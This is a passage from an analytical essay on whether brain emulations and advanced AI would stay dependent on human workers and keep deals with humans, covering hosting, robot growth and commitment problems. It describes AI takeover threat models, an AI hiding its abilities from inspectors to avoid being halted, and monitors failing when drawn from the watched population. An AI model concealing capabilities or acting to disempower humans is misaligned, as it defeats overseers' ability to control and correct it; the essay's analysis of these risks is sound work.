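The last row shows how a country could do better without an alliance. If the city could produce 15 a year more in Canada than anywhere else, Canada could add 15 to its price and return to its old income of 25. Land alone would rarely give a country such an advantage, since many countries have cold air and empty fields. Fewer have a spare gigawatt, and fewer still may have courts that a tenant spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year would trust not to hand its file to a rival. An existing community of emulations would also be worth paying for, so the first country to host a city might keep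 an advantage for a long time.

The proof holds only if the buyer cares about nothing but price. That might be true of an AI, but emulations could prefer the country where they grew up and where their children live, and pay extra to stay there. Investors who chose the site for them would not share this preference.

### Which humans would benefit?

Even where a chokepoint exists, the benefits go to the people who control it. Mohseni works through a case in which 5% of humans control what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. That 5% stay above their baseline until the AI could produce 92% of its full output without human cooperation, even if it cares nothing for them.

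The other 95% have much less protection. They stay above their baseline only if the AI gives human well-being a weight of at least 0.81 out of 1 when it can produce half its output alone, and at least 0.96 when it can produce 90% alone. A figure for humanity as a whole doesn't show this, because the average can be above the baseline while most people are below it.

The gap comes from two of Mohseni's assumptions: that the larger group has less than half the small group's bargaining power, and that it loses four times as much from a conflict. If it had the same bargaining power and exposure to conflict as the small group, it would need no care from an AI that could produce half its output alone. The first assumption is easy to defend, since ordinary people can replace and so undercut one another, as the three countries did. The second seems plausible for people with no savings, but the exact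 numbers are illustrative.

The retired teacher would be in the larger group even if she lived in the winning country. Her government might collect a large income from emulations and need very little from her. Mohseni cites the political scientist Michael Ross, whose work on oil suggests that states become less accountable when they depend little on their citizens' taxes. Income from an emulation city could have the same effect. She would be better off if she could still vote out a government that kept the money, and worse off if her country had lost the bidding.

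### Leaving territory behind

Emulations might try to avoid depending on any one host's law. The mildest way to do this is to use a data embassy. Estonia, which keeps most of its public records only in digital form, agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to store copies of its most important databases in a Luxembourg data center. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the building without Estonia's permission, much as they may not enter an embassy.

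An emulation housed in an embassy would be safer from a search or surprise seizure, but it would still use the local grid. It would also need a country to sponsor it, since a private tenant cannot open an embassy. Small countries might sell this protection, much as some now register foreign ships, and if enough did, competition would lower the price.

Hosting servers on sea platforms has worked poorly so far. In 2000 the company HavenCo began hosting servers on Sealand, an old gun platform off the English coast whose owners claim it is a sovereign state. It attracted few customers and shut down within a decade. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state has jurisdiction over artificial structures up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Farther out, a ship is normally under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies.

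The engine of a very large container ship can produce as much as 80 megawatts, enough for three emulations, and seawater could cool the chips. The ship would have to buy about 100 tonnes of fuel a day for each emulation, but no single port could charge much for it, because the next port would sell it too. Navies would be a bigger threat than ports, since they could easily find and board a ship.

Data centers in orbit would be more independent of the grid. In May 2025 China launched 12 satellites built to process data in space, the first of a planned constellation of thousands. That November the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip. An emulation needs 20,000 of them. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites.

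Generating 26 megawatts in space, about 260 times the average output of the International Space Station's panels, would take about 76,000 square meters of solar panels. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so the chips would also need more than 20,000 square meters of radiators. The satellites would have to fly close together because, at five times human speed, an emulation's chips have about nine microseconds in each step to exchange signals, and light travels only 2.7 kilometers in that time. Google's design study put 81 satellites in a cluster about two kilometers across, so the distances may be manageable, but a cluster that tight would be an easy target.

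Emulations in orbit would still be subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorize and supervise what private companies do in space. An operator could register in a friendlier country, which would renew the competition between countries to attract operators, but it would still need a launch from one of the few countries that can send heavy cargo to orbit.

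The satellites would need regular deliveries of replacement chips. If 1% of chips failed each month, an emulation running on 20,000 chips would lose 200 a month, with nobody on hand to replace them. No utility on Earth could cut off the emulation's power, but it would slow down and eventually stop if people refused to make or launch replacement chips.

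## How long would emulations need human workers and industry?

Emulations would need human workers until machines did all the work of keeping the emulations running. That work includes mining, electrical work and repairing pumps, as well as making replacement chips.

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test of AI self-sufficiency in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI systems pass if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The same test works for emulations, which would run on similar chips.

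To do without human workers and industry, machines would have to maintain their power supply, chips and buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power stations. Robots would do the physical work, and other robots would have to build and repair them. In the long run, the machines would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

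Emulations might need human workers for a while after the technology to replace them was ready. Even if AI systems could run every power station, the grid might fail if the people still doing the work stopped before the AIs had built enough robots to take over. Cotra expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, because that would be faster and cheaper. The need for people might last longer if governments kept them in those jobs.

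### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about self-driving cars, debated the question with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), published by the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

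Whether human workers have any leverage over emulations could depend on which forecast is right. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s. If Cotra is right, machines would probably have been self-sufficient for a decade by then, and the first emulations would depend on whoever controlled the machines. If machines became self-sufficient in 2076, Lee's median date, emulations would need human workers for more than 25 years.

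Emulations might also arrive earlier with AI's help. Binder estimates that very capable AI could develop emulation in about a year, which is probably less time than it would take to build robots for every mine and power station. Human workers would then have some leverage even on Cotra's forecast, but perhaps only for a few years.

### Hands, elbows and repair bills

Much of Lee's doubt concerns robot bodies. Robots can already dance, but picking up something fragile is harder because the hand has to apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so developers have no such data to train them on. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and lidar to their cameras.

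Lee also worries about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Durability affects growth as well as cost. To double their number in a year, a hundred robots have to build another hundred if they last for decades, but two hundred if the originals wear out within the year.

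Even after somebody builds a robot with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. He saw sidewalk delivery robots working well at George Mason University six years ago and thought they would soon be everywhere. Their maker has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

Cotra thinks robots' minds hold them back more than their bodies do. If so, better AI would quickly make existing bodies much more useful. She also thinks that a very capable AI might skip today's kind of robot and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find some way, but he thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

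### What chip workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing, and nobody has written much of this knowledge down.

Emulations could not wait decades for new chips. If 1% of their working chips failed each month and none were replaced, they would lose half of them in just under six years and about 90% in twenty.

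Cotra has two answers. AI systems may already have learned these jobs by then, because companies could profit from training them. Or the AIs may learn well enough to work them out from textbooks and trial and error.

Lee was unsure how much profit would come from replacing a chip factory's workers, since this would save their salaries but might not increase chip output. He suspected that chipmakers had already automated most of the routine work, leaving people to do repairs and tasks that need rare expertise. Cotra replied that the big gains would come from building more factories, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply. Lee agreed that this would be profitable, but thought the main obstacle might be the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge.

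Cotra makes the stronger argument in this exchange about motive, because the scarcity that gives chip workers leverage also gives companies a reason to replace them. That doesn't settle whether machines can learn the work, and neither participant had measured how much of it people still do. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people in it.

### Thousands of workers or tens of millions?

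Emulations could get most of the benefit of self-sufficiency while still needing some people. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled workers who keep an AI population going, wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do. Lee thought such a society would be possible at least ten years before robots could replace people completely, but that it would take tens of millions of workers.

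Cotra pictured millions of robots, with a few thousand people to do whatever the robots could not. Lee objected that the leftover work would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the job, somebody has to be at that mine. The same goes for telephone poles, forests and crawl spaces. He was not sure whether the number of people needed would be in the millions or hundreds of millions.

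The number of human workers emulations need matters because a small group is easier to bribe or threaten. Paying 5,000 workers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, about as much as renting chips for 14 emulations at today's prices. Paying 50 million workers that much would cost $50 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Cotra worries that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a few coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to support a takeover.

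Directing workers through earpieces would weaken their leverage further. A company cannot easily replace an experienced chip engineer, but almost any healthy adult can follow spoken instructions. If a thousand such workers went on strike, billions of other people could do their jobs, and some would accept less pay.

### Why leverage would shrink before self-sufficiency

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra describes how an industry could gradually stop needing people. If everyone left farming today, the tractors would stop and output would fall to zero. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner only hinders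 a computer.

To be minimally self-sufficient, emulations need only reach adequacy in the industries that keep their machines running. They could then survive without people but might lose 95% of their output. People would therefore still have a lot to withhold at that stage, but nothing once emulations reached supremacy.

A strike could become ineffective much earlier than this, though, because emulations would only have to outlast the strikers. With three years of spare parts and robots that could install them, they could get through a two-year strike without knowing how to make chips. Emulations that controlled the police might also force people to work, and Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world while they still needed people for important physical tasks.

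### How fast could robots multiply?

Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about 13 doublings. That is about 13 years at one doubling a year, or about 13 months at one a month.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI might at first direct human workers through phones and cameras. Better instructions might double each worker's output and better management might triple it, while people leaving office jobs might double the number of manual workers. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. Human labor would be very valuable during this stage, but the cameras would also record how people do their jobs, and robots could learn from the recordings.

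Robots would gradually take over the physical work, including making more robots. Forethought estimates that their number would at first double in about a year, based on two calculations. In the first, American factories produced about half as much value in 2022 as their buildings and equipment were worth, so they could in principle reproduce themselves in about two years. AI control might speed this up by a factor of two to four. In the second, a humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories would lengthen that to a year or two, and savings on human staff would shorten it again to about one. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its appendix at one point gives the doubling time as "a few years".

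Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives similar estimates based on historical evidence. If robot makers sped up production as much as manufacturers did in comparable wartime surges, output of established robot types would double every 10 to 16 months.

Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, all 13 doublings would take a little under six years.

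Forethought thinks very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Fruit flies can double in days, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that some floating plants do so in less than two days. These examples show that living things can copy themselves quickly, but not that machines could build chip factories at that speed.

Yearly doublings might also take a while to begin. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an essay on how AI could transform industry, forecasts that human industry would first spend three to five years converting to robot production. Workers could exert a lot of pressure by withholding their labor during those years, because they would still be running the factories that made their replacements.

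At first, much of the money for automation might come from human savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the point at which machines and other capital earn enough to pay for further automation without workers' savings. Before then, people could in theory refuse to invest. But millions of savers would have to act together, and each would be giving up a good return.

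### Hanson's monthly doublings

Hanson expected the whole economy, not just the number of robots, to double about every month. One of his arguments starts from a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. It could copy itself in a week if it made the other half just as fast, or in five weeks if the other half took ten times as long. But the parts such a printer cannot make include its motors and electronics, and making electronics requires the whole chip industry.

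Hanson's other argument is that growth has sped up before. The growth rate rose more than fiftyfold when foraging gave way to farming, and again when farming gave way to industry. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. He admitted that this clue, which relies on two past cases, was weak.

Factories are a more immediate problem. According to Epoch AI, building one usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, though it can take as little as six, and at least two years in most Western countries. If the number of robots doubled every month and a factory took six months to build, its builders would have to plan for 64 times the output needed when they started. Emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would have 83 subjective years to plan each month's construction, but their speed would not make concrete set faster.

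Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy the "single craziest claim" in Hanson's book. He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce natural resources, would slow growth. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, and in a post on Econlib (2016) he predicted that the economy would never double in a year, whatever happened with AI. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation might remove its obstacles if doing so let it dominate the world. Caplan answered that faster growth runs into more bottlenecks, so emulations would have to overcome "an accelerating series" of them.

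Caplan's argument is strong against the idea that the world economy could double every month, but emulations could become independent without such growth, because they would need only the industries that support them. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled in number about every two years, while the world economy grew far more slowly.

Bottlenecks could also help humans. Caplan pointed out that if emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual slow pace. If robots took over 99% of the work in an industry and people kept the last 1%, the same workforce could support a hundred times as much output, so most of the workers would be unnecessary at first. After six or seven doublings of output, the industry would need all of them again and could not grow further without finding more people or automating the last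 1%. At one doubling a year, workers might have little leverage for several years and then suddenly have a great deal.

### Robot production in 2026

Humanoid robots have multiplied quickly so far. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to data from the research firm IDC in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) mentions a lower worldwide count of 19,100, while Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report an industry figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. The highest and lowest counts differ by only about one doubling.

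IDC expects annual shipments to pass 750,000 in 2030, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). To reach that, shipments would have to double nearly four times from the 2026 rate, or about once a year. If they kept doubling every year and no robots wore out, there would be 100 million robots by early 2037, about a year after Cotra's ten years end.

However, most of today's humanoids do not replace workers. About 69% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to uses such as research, education, performances and government centers that collect training data, down from 84% in 2025. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Shipment figures are the kind of evidence he asked for, but they don't measure costs or ease of repair, which he also wanted to see improve.

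Ordinary industrial robots are far more common, and their number is growing much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year, a rate that would double the total about every eight years. Lee expects companies to keep preferring specialized machines like these, with people to load and repair them.

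| How often robots double | Time for 13 doublings |
|---|---|
| Every eight years, like industrial robots today | about 105 years |
| Every year | 13 years |
| Every year at first, then twice as fast after every three doublings | just under 6 years |
| Every month | 13 months |

People still run the factories that make robots, so fast growth in shipments does not yet mean that robots are becoming independent. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes this ordinary growth from growth in which robots build robots. A billion humanoids by 2050 would be only about a tenth of humanity, and in the paper's baseline scenario humanoids still do not outnumber people by 2100. But robots would not need to outnumber people to replace them, because a billion robots working day and night could put in as many hours as three billion people.

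### Emulated engineers and robot bodies

Cotra and Lee were discussing AI, so applying their arguments to emulations requires inference. The biggest difference is that an emulated chip engineer would keep her tacit knowledge, which weakens Lee's argument about what would happen if the industry's workers disappeared.

One engineer would not be enough, since Lee's point was that thousands of people each know different things. Running 2,000 emulated engineers at once would take about twice as many AI chips as the world had in March 2026. But the factory could store them for about $70,000 a month each, or about $140 million a month in total, and wake the right one when a machine broke down. An industry whose largest factories cost more than $10 billion each might be able to afford this. Some of the engineers would have to keep working so that their knowledge stayed current as the machines changed.

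An employer would need only one willing expert for each kind of machine, and could copy that person as often as the hardware allowed. It would not have to scan thousands of people, which would be much harder than storing them, especially if each scan destroyed a brain. Copying willing experts could also help the employer replace any emulated engineers who might take their former colleagues' side in a strike.

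Emulations could also operate robots remotely. This would give robots the human-level minds that Cotra thinks they lack, but it would not improve the robots' hands or make their elbows last longer. Some of an engineer's skill might be useless without a human body. An emulated engineer who used to find faulty pumps by feeling them vibrate would need a robot that could feel the vibration too. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that perhaps 20% of emulations would do physical work, and notes that all of them would live on hardware that needs physical upkeep.

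Early emulations would be far more expensive robot operators than humans. If an emulation ran at five times human speed and cost $40,000 an hour, it could take turns controlling five robots at $8,000 an hour each. A person with a headset could operate a robot for an ordinary wage.

There would also be too few emulations to run an industry. At five times human speed, an emulation that slept a third of the time would be awake for 560 hours a week, the combined working hours of 14 full-time workers. The world's AI chips in March 2026 could have run about 1,000 emulations, which would do the work of 14,000 people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Until emulation became far cheaper, AI would have to control nearly all the robots, so emulations could stop depending on human workers only by depending on AI.

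## Why would emulations keep a deal once they no longer need humans?

Suppose emulations agree to pay humans a fifth of their income forever, and humans keep the mines and chip factories running in return. Twenty years later, robots directed by AI run both. The emulations could then stop paying without losing anything they need. Humans who expect this may refuse to sign, or may try to stop anyone from building the robots.

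### Promises from a side that is getting stronger

Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain wars. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a peaceful division both would prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes how they can fail to reach one even when they understand each other perfectly. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

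The problem also arises when one side is growing stronger and the other could still stop it. In the earlier example, humans and emulations produce 100 a year together, emulations could produce 30 alone, and humans get 40. Suppose humans can block the robots by refusing to supply motors, and would then keep getting 40 a year. If they supply the motors, total output rises to 300 next year, but emulations could produce 285 alone. Humans can still produce 10 alone, so cooperation adds only 5, and humans get 12.5.

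| | Humans get each year | Emulations get each year |
|---|---|---|
| Humans block the robots | 40 | 60 |
| Humans allow them, with no promise | 12.5 | 287.5 |
| Humans allow them, and emulations keep a promise to pay 50 | 50 | 250 |

Emulations would promise humans 50 a year in return for the motors, since they would keep 250 instead of 60. But once they had the robots, they could produce 285 alone, so they would gain by breaking the promise. Humans can foresee this, so they block the robots, and both sides miss a deal that would have made them better off.

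Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that agreements break down this way when power shifts far and fast. After a small shift, the rising side could pay compensation in advance. If humans expected their income to fall from 40 to 38, they would lose 2 a year, which is worth 20 today at 10% interest, and emulations could pay that out of this year's income of 60. A fall from 40 to 12.5 would cost humans the equivalent of 275 today, over four times what emulations earn this year. Emulations would have to pay most of it later, when they no longer had a reason to. They could borrow the money, but if the lenders were human, humans would still be relying on emulations to pay them back.

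Mohseni builds the same problem into the model of humans and AI. The two sides first agree on a division. Humans can then freeze things as they are, or let the AI become more capable and independent and then bargain again. They freeze if they expect the second bargain to be worse for them than the first. If the AI could commit in advance to a later division, humans would freeze only when no later division could make one side better off without hurting the other.

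In a worked example, the AI becomes 50 times as capable between the two bargains, and Mohseni tries 1,681 combinations of later independence and bargaining power. Humans wastefully halt the transition in 65% of these cases if the AI cares nothing for them, and in 86% if it gives their well-being a weight of 0.8 out of 1. The figure rises because the more caring AI treats humans better at first, so they have more to lose. The wasteful halts disappear only when the weight is above about 0.995.

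That threshold is so high because the AI in the example wants ever more resources. Emulations who wanted only comfortable lives might need to care much less. But if the first emulations were generous to the families they had just left, the people who benefited might be the most anxious to block anything that could end that generosity.

Emulations who expected humans to block the robots would also have a reason to hide how independent they were. In another of Mohseni's results, an AI conceals its abilities if it gives up less by hiding them than it can expect to gain. If it would gain 100 by avoiding a halt, and inspectors catch half of those who hide, hiding is worthwhile as long as the AI gives up less than 50 to do it. A friendly AI would hide for the same reason as a hostile one, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not show that it meant harm. Emulations could not easily pretend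 to be stupid in front of people who had known the originals, but they could hide a warehouse of spare chips or a second supplier of motors.

Both sides might also fear a surprise attack. Suppose whichever side struck first would win 70% of the time, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 15% of what was at stake. Striking first would be worth 55% of the stakes to either side, and no peaceful division could give both sides that much. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself, because even in July 1914 leaders did not reason this way. He thought it more often leaves less room for agreement. The advantage could be large for emulations running a thousand times faster than humans, because they could spend almost three subjective years preparing an attack in one calendar day, while humans could shut off the cooling pumps in seconds.

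### Would robbing humans frighten everyone else?

Hanson's main reason for hope is that emulations might not be able to rob humans without alarming one another. He compares humans to retirees, in a passage that Caplan quotes at length in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016). Workers don't rob retirees, Hanson argues, because doing so would endanger the legal, financial and political systems that workers also rely on, and because many workers have retired friends and relatives. Both reasons would apply to emulations only if they shared institutions with humans and kept many direct ties to them.

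Workers also expect to retire, whereas no emulation expects to become a biological human. Hanson conceded this but pointed out that retired emulations would be vulnerable much as humans would be.

An emulation could soon have to retire and live on its savings, so it would want a firm rule against robbing people who no longer work. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that uploads might go crazy or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. At a thousand times human speed, three hundred years pass in less than four months.

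Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, makes a related argument about AI in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. He would let sufficiently advanced AI systems earn wages, own property and sign contracts. Humans might do no work and live on their investments. Assadi argues that humans would be safe because AI systems that stole from them would damage the capital markets in which the systems kept their own wealth.

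Assadi argues that the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars, because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who may soon lose their property have little reason to work. The 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution, and they would win a war. Assadi's example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though confiscation probably caused only part of the collapse because there was also a civil war.

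Filan objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans, while humans who produce nothing would be very unlike the AI systems doing all the work. Those systems could rob everyone who was useless and leave everyone useful alone. Assadi answered that a useful AI would expect newer models to replace it. It would then be living on its savings, just like the humans, so it would not want to set a precedent for robbing the useless. Even a model that could never become obsolete might worry that its less advanced coworkers would strike or demand higher pay.

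The argument fits emulations better than AI in one respect, because emulations would come from people who wanted to retire, whereas Assadi was unsure whether AI ever would. But emulations could limit the robbery to biological humans, a group no emulation could ever join. Other emulations would then be frightened only if they doubted that the robbers would stop there.

Fear of economic damage is more likely to stop emulations from confiscating human wealth if humans own a small share of all wealth. Suppose confiscation would permanently reduce the total income from wealth by 30%, from 100 to 70. If humans own 90% of the wealth, emulations who take everything raise their income from 10 to 70. If humans own only 10%, the emulations' income falls from 90 to 70, so confiscation would leave them worse off.

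Emulations would have the most to gain from robbing humans early on, when humans still owned nearly everything, but that is also when they would need humans most. The danger would be greatest if emulations became independent quickly, while humans still owned most of the world.

Temporary damage would deter much less than permanent damage. At 10% interest, an 80% fall in income that lasts five years is about as bad as a permanent fall of 30%. If robbing humans caused a Russian-style collapse with a quick recovery, it would be unprofitable only if humans owned less than about a third of all wealth.

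Filan also pointed out that AI has more to gain from conquest than an army in Alaska would, because it could run more copies of itself on captured computers. Emulations could do the same. Assadi replied that computers are much easier to break than land, so owners about to lose a data center could destroy it first. Humans could also threaten to destroy a data center they owned, if they could still get into the building.

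Filan's other worry was that AI might develop forms of cooperation too complicated for humans to join. Assadi compared this with a man selling ice cream on a beach, who does not understand Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon does not rob him. Assadi added that this works if both grew up within the same system of property rights. Emulations would meet that condition more clearly than AI, since they would remember owning a house or having a bank account.

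Pigs are a harder case for Assadi. They can presumably understand not wanting to die, yet people kill them without fearing that more powerful beings might treat people the same way. Assadi replied that pigs do not respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never considered how AI might treat them. Emulations that shared the world with AI could hardly avoid considering how it might treat them. But Assadi had little hope for humans who carried out a campaign of terrorism against AI. If the same is true of emulations, humans cannot easily combine this kind of protection with threats of sabotage, which would be one of their last sources of leverage.

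### Does trade give emulations a reason to behave?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who favor property and contract rights for AI, argue that profits from trade would give AI systems a reason to keep deals. As Assadi explained their proposal to Filan, AI systems would want to hire humans for work such as maintaining data centers. An AI that could make enforceable contracts could hire them repeatedly, and it would lose the future profits if it attacked them.

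In the example from the early emulation era, emulations get 60 a year with human cooperation and 30 without it. Cooperation is worth 30 a year to them, which has a present value of 300 at 10% interest. If stealing from humans would end the cooperation, a theft of less than 300 would leave them worse off. Once robots let emulations produce 85 a year alone, they get 87.5 with cooperation, so ending it would lose them only 2.5 a year, with a present value of 25. A theft of 100 would then be profitable, although it would have been a net loss before the robots.

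Repeated trade also protects people only if they survive the first betrayal and can punish it later. Fearon made this point about gunslingers, who cannot retaliate once they have been shot.

Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which, in a passage Mohseni quotes, "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni argues that the gains from trade disappear as AI becomes independent, and cites the horses and mules of the United States, most of which were gone after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike humans, however, horses could not own shares in the companies that made the tractors. Assadi's argument could still protect humans once AI is independent because it does not depend on demand for human labor.

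In 2009 Hanson argued that a law everyone accepts matters more than shared values, and that humans could live on what they own under such a law. Someone would have to enforce their claims, though. Mohseni replies that once humans have no leverage, the law protects them only if its enforcers choose to protect them or the AI has some built-in constraint. The enforcers' values would then matter as much as the AI's values did before.

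Police who could keep up with fast emulations would probably be emulations themselves. Mohseni's result about AI shows how such policing might fail. Suppose law-abiding emulations give a fifth of their resources to humans. When all the police are honest, they catch 80% of those who refuse and confiscate half of what they hold, so the expected penalty is 40%, twice what is needed to make cheating unprofitable. But the police come from the same population, and dishonest officers catch nobody. If half of all emulations are cheats, the expected penalty falls to 20%. Cheating dies out if fewer than half cheat and spreads to everyone if more do.

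Mohseni recommends choosing the monitors from outside the population they watch. Biological humans could monitor emulations running at about five times human speed, but not a thousand times.

Humans might instead rely on their ability to do damage. In the earlier example, a threat to wreck power lines raised their income from 12.5 to 20, so it cost emulations 7.5 a year, a present value of 75. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. The threat to the power lines might protect humans for a while, but by the same logic, emulations would have a reason to look for a way to disarm humans permanently for less than 75 and, if they found one, to stop paying and attack.

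### Losing power without being robbed

Humans could also lose most of their influence while emulations obeyed every law. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital in Europe and ran most of its governments. Nobody was in a better position to buy the factories and railways. Yet they lost their dominance within about two centuries, in several countries without a revolution.

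Much of the new wealth came from newly founded firms. Their founders often started with a small loan and reinvested the profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in early. Landowners could charge a factory rent, but they could not capture everything it earned because they did not know how profitable it was. Humans who owned shares in every existing company would have the same trouble with new companies founded by emulations.

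Even small losses to newcomers add up. Suppose the economy renews itself in rounds, and in each round the existing owners keep 99% of the wealth while newcomers get 1%. The original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. If existing owners keep only 80% each round, the original owners' share halves after about three rounds and falls to 11% after ten. Ten rounds might not take long in an economy that doubled every month.

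Shareholders would also find it hard to use their remaining votes. They already know much less about a company than its managers do, and the gap would widen if the managers also thought faster.

None of this would necessarily make humans poor. If the economy grew a thousandfold and their share fell to 1%, they would own ten times as much as everyone owns today. A small share would also be less worth stealing. But humans would have less say over the laws that protected it, and they could be outbid for land or electricity, whose supply might grow more slowly than the rest of the economy.

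### Caplan's calculation

Caplan did not think that shared institutions would hold for long. He converted a 0.5% risk per generation into a risk of around 40% per calendar year, which requires about 100 independent generations a year. At 30 years each, 100 generations would span 3,000 years, which fits his statement that emulations experience millennia in a human year.

With generations of 30 years instead of 25, the risk depends on speed as follows.

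| Speed-up | Generations per calendar year | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100 | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 15% | 81% |
| 5 | one-sixth | 0.08% | 0.8% |

If emulations ran at five times human speed, about the most that early hardware would allow, the risk would take a century to reach 8%. In Hanson's scenario, the whole era lasts a year or two, and at a thousand times human speed the risk would reach about 28% in two years.

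In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had offered a hope and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what came after the em era even if humans survived it. Caplan was not satisfied and asked, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?"

One possible answer is that the risks in different generations are correlated. The 0.5% may be the chance that emulations turn out to be the kind of people who would rob humans as soon as they could. If they are not, later generations might be no more likely to rob humans than the first, and the total risk would stay close to 0.5% however many generations passed. Schools, courts and family traditions could make one generation resemble the next.

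But the risk could also rise as emulations grew apart from humans. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan expects this to take only a few generations. If the risk began at 0.5% per generation and rose by a tenth of a percentage point with each generation, the total risk over 33 generations would be about 50%, compared with 15% if it stayed at 0.5%.

It is also unclear what would count as a generation of emulations. Emulations would not have to die after 80 years, so those who remembered living among humans could stay in power for a long time. Hanson guesses that old minds lose the ability to learn, which suggests that they would eventually have to give way. But their successors could also remember living among humans, because emulations could restart an early archived copy, who would remember having dinner with her biological daughter the week before.

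Caplan expected emulations to be docile and to pose no serious threat even in the long run, so his 40% figure was a criticism of Hanson's scenario, not a forecast.

### Copies that would die for one another

Hanson's and Assadi's arguments both depend on emulations being divided enough to worry about one another. If emulations acted as one group, they could rob humans without any of them fearing they would be robbed next. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favor superorganisms, his term for groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

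Superorganisms would get most of their advantage from being able to delete members freely. A group could treat all its workers like the hospital's emulated surgeon, loading a rested copy for each short job and deleting it afterward. Shulman thought this might make workers several times more productive on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try a new teaching method on thousands of copies, keep the best students and delete the rest. An emulation who cared about her own survival would try to escape. If wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for chips.

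Some people might join such a group without much persuasion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third believed, or leaned toward believing, that the person survives. A volunteer with that view might see her deletion as no great loss if a copy from the night before took her place. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for her country.

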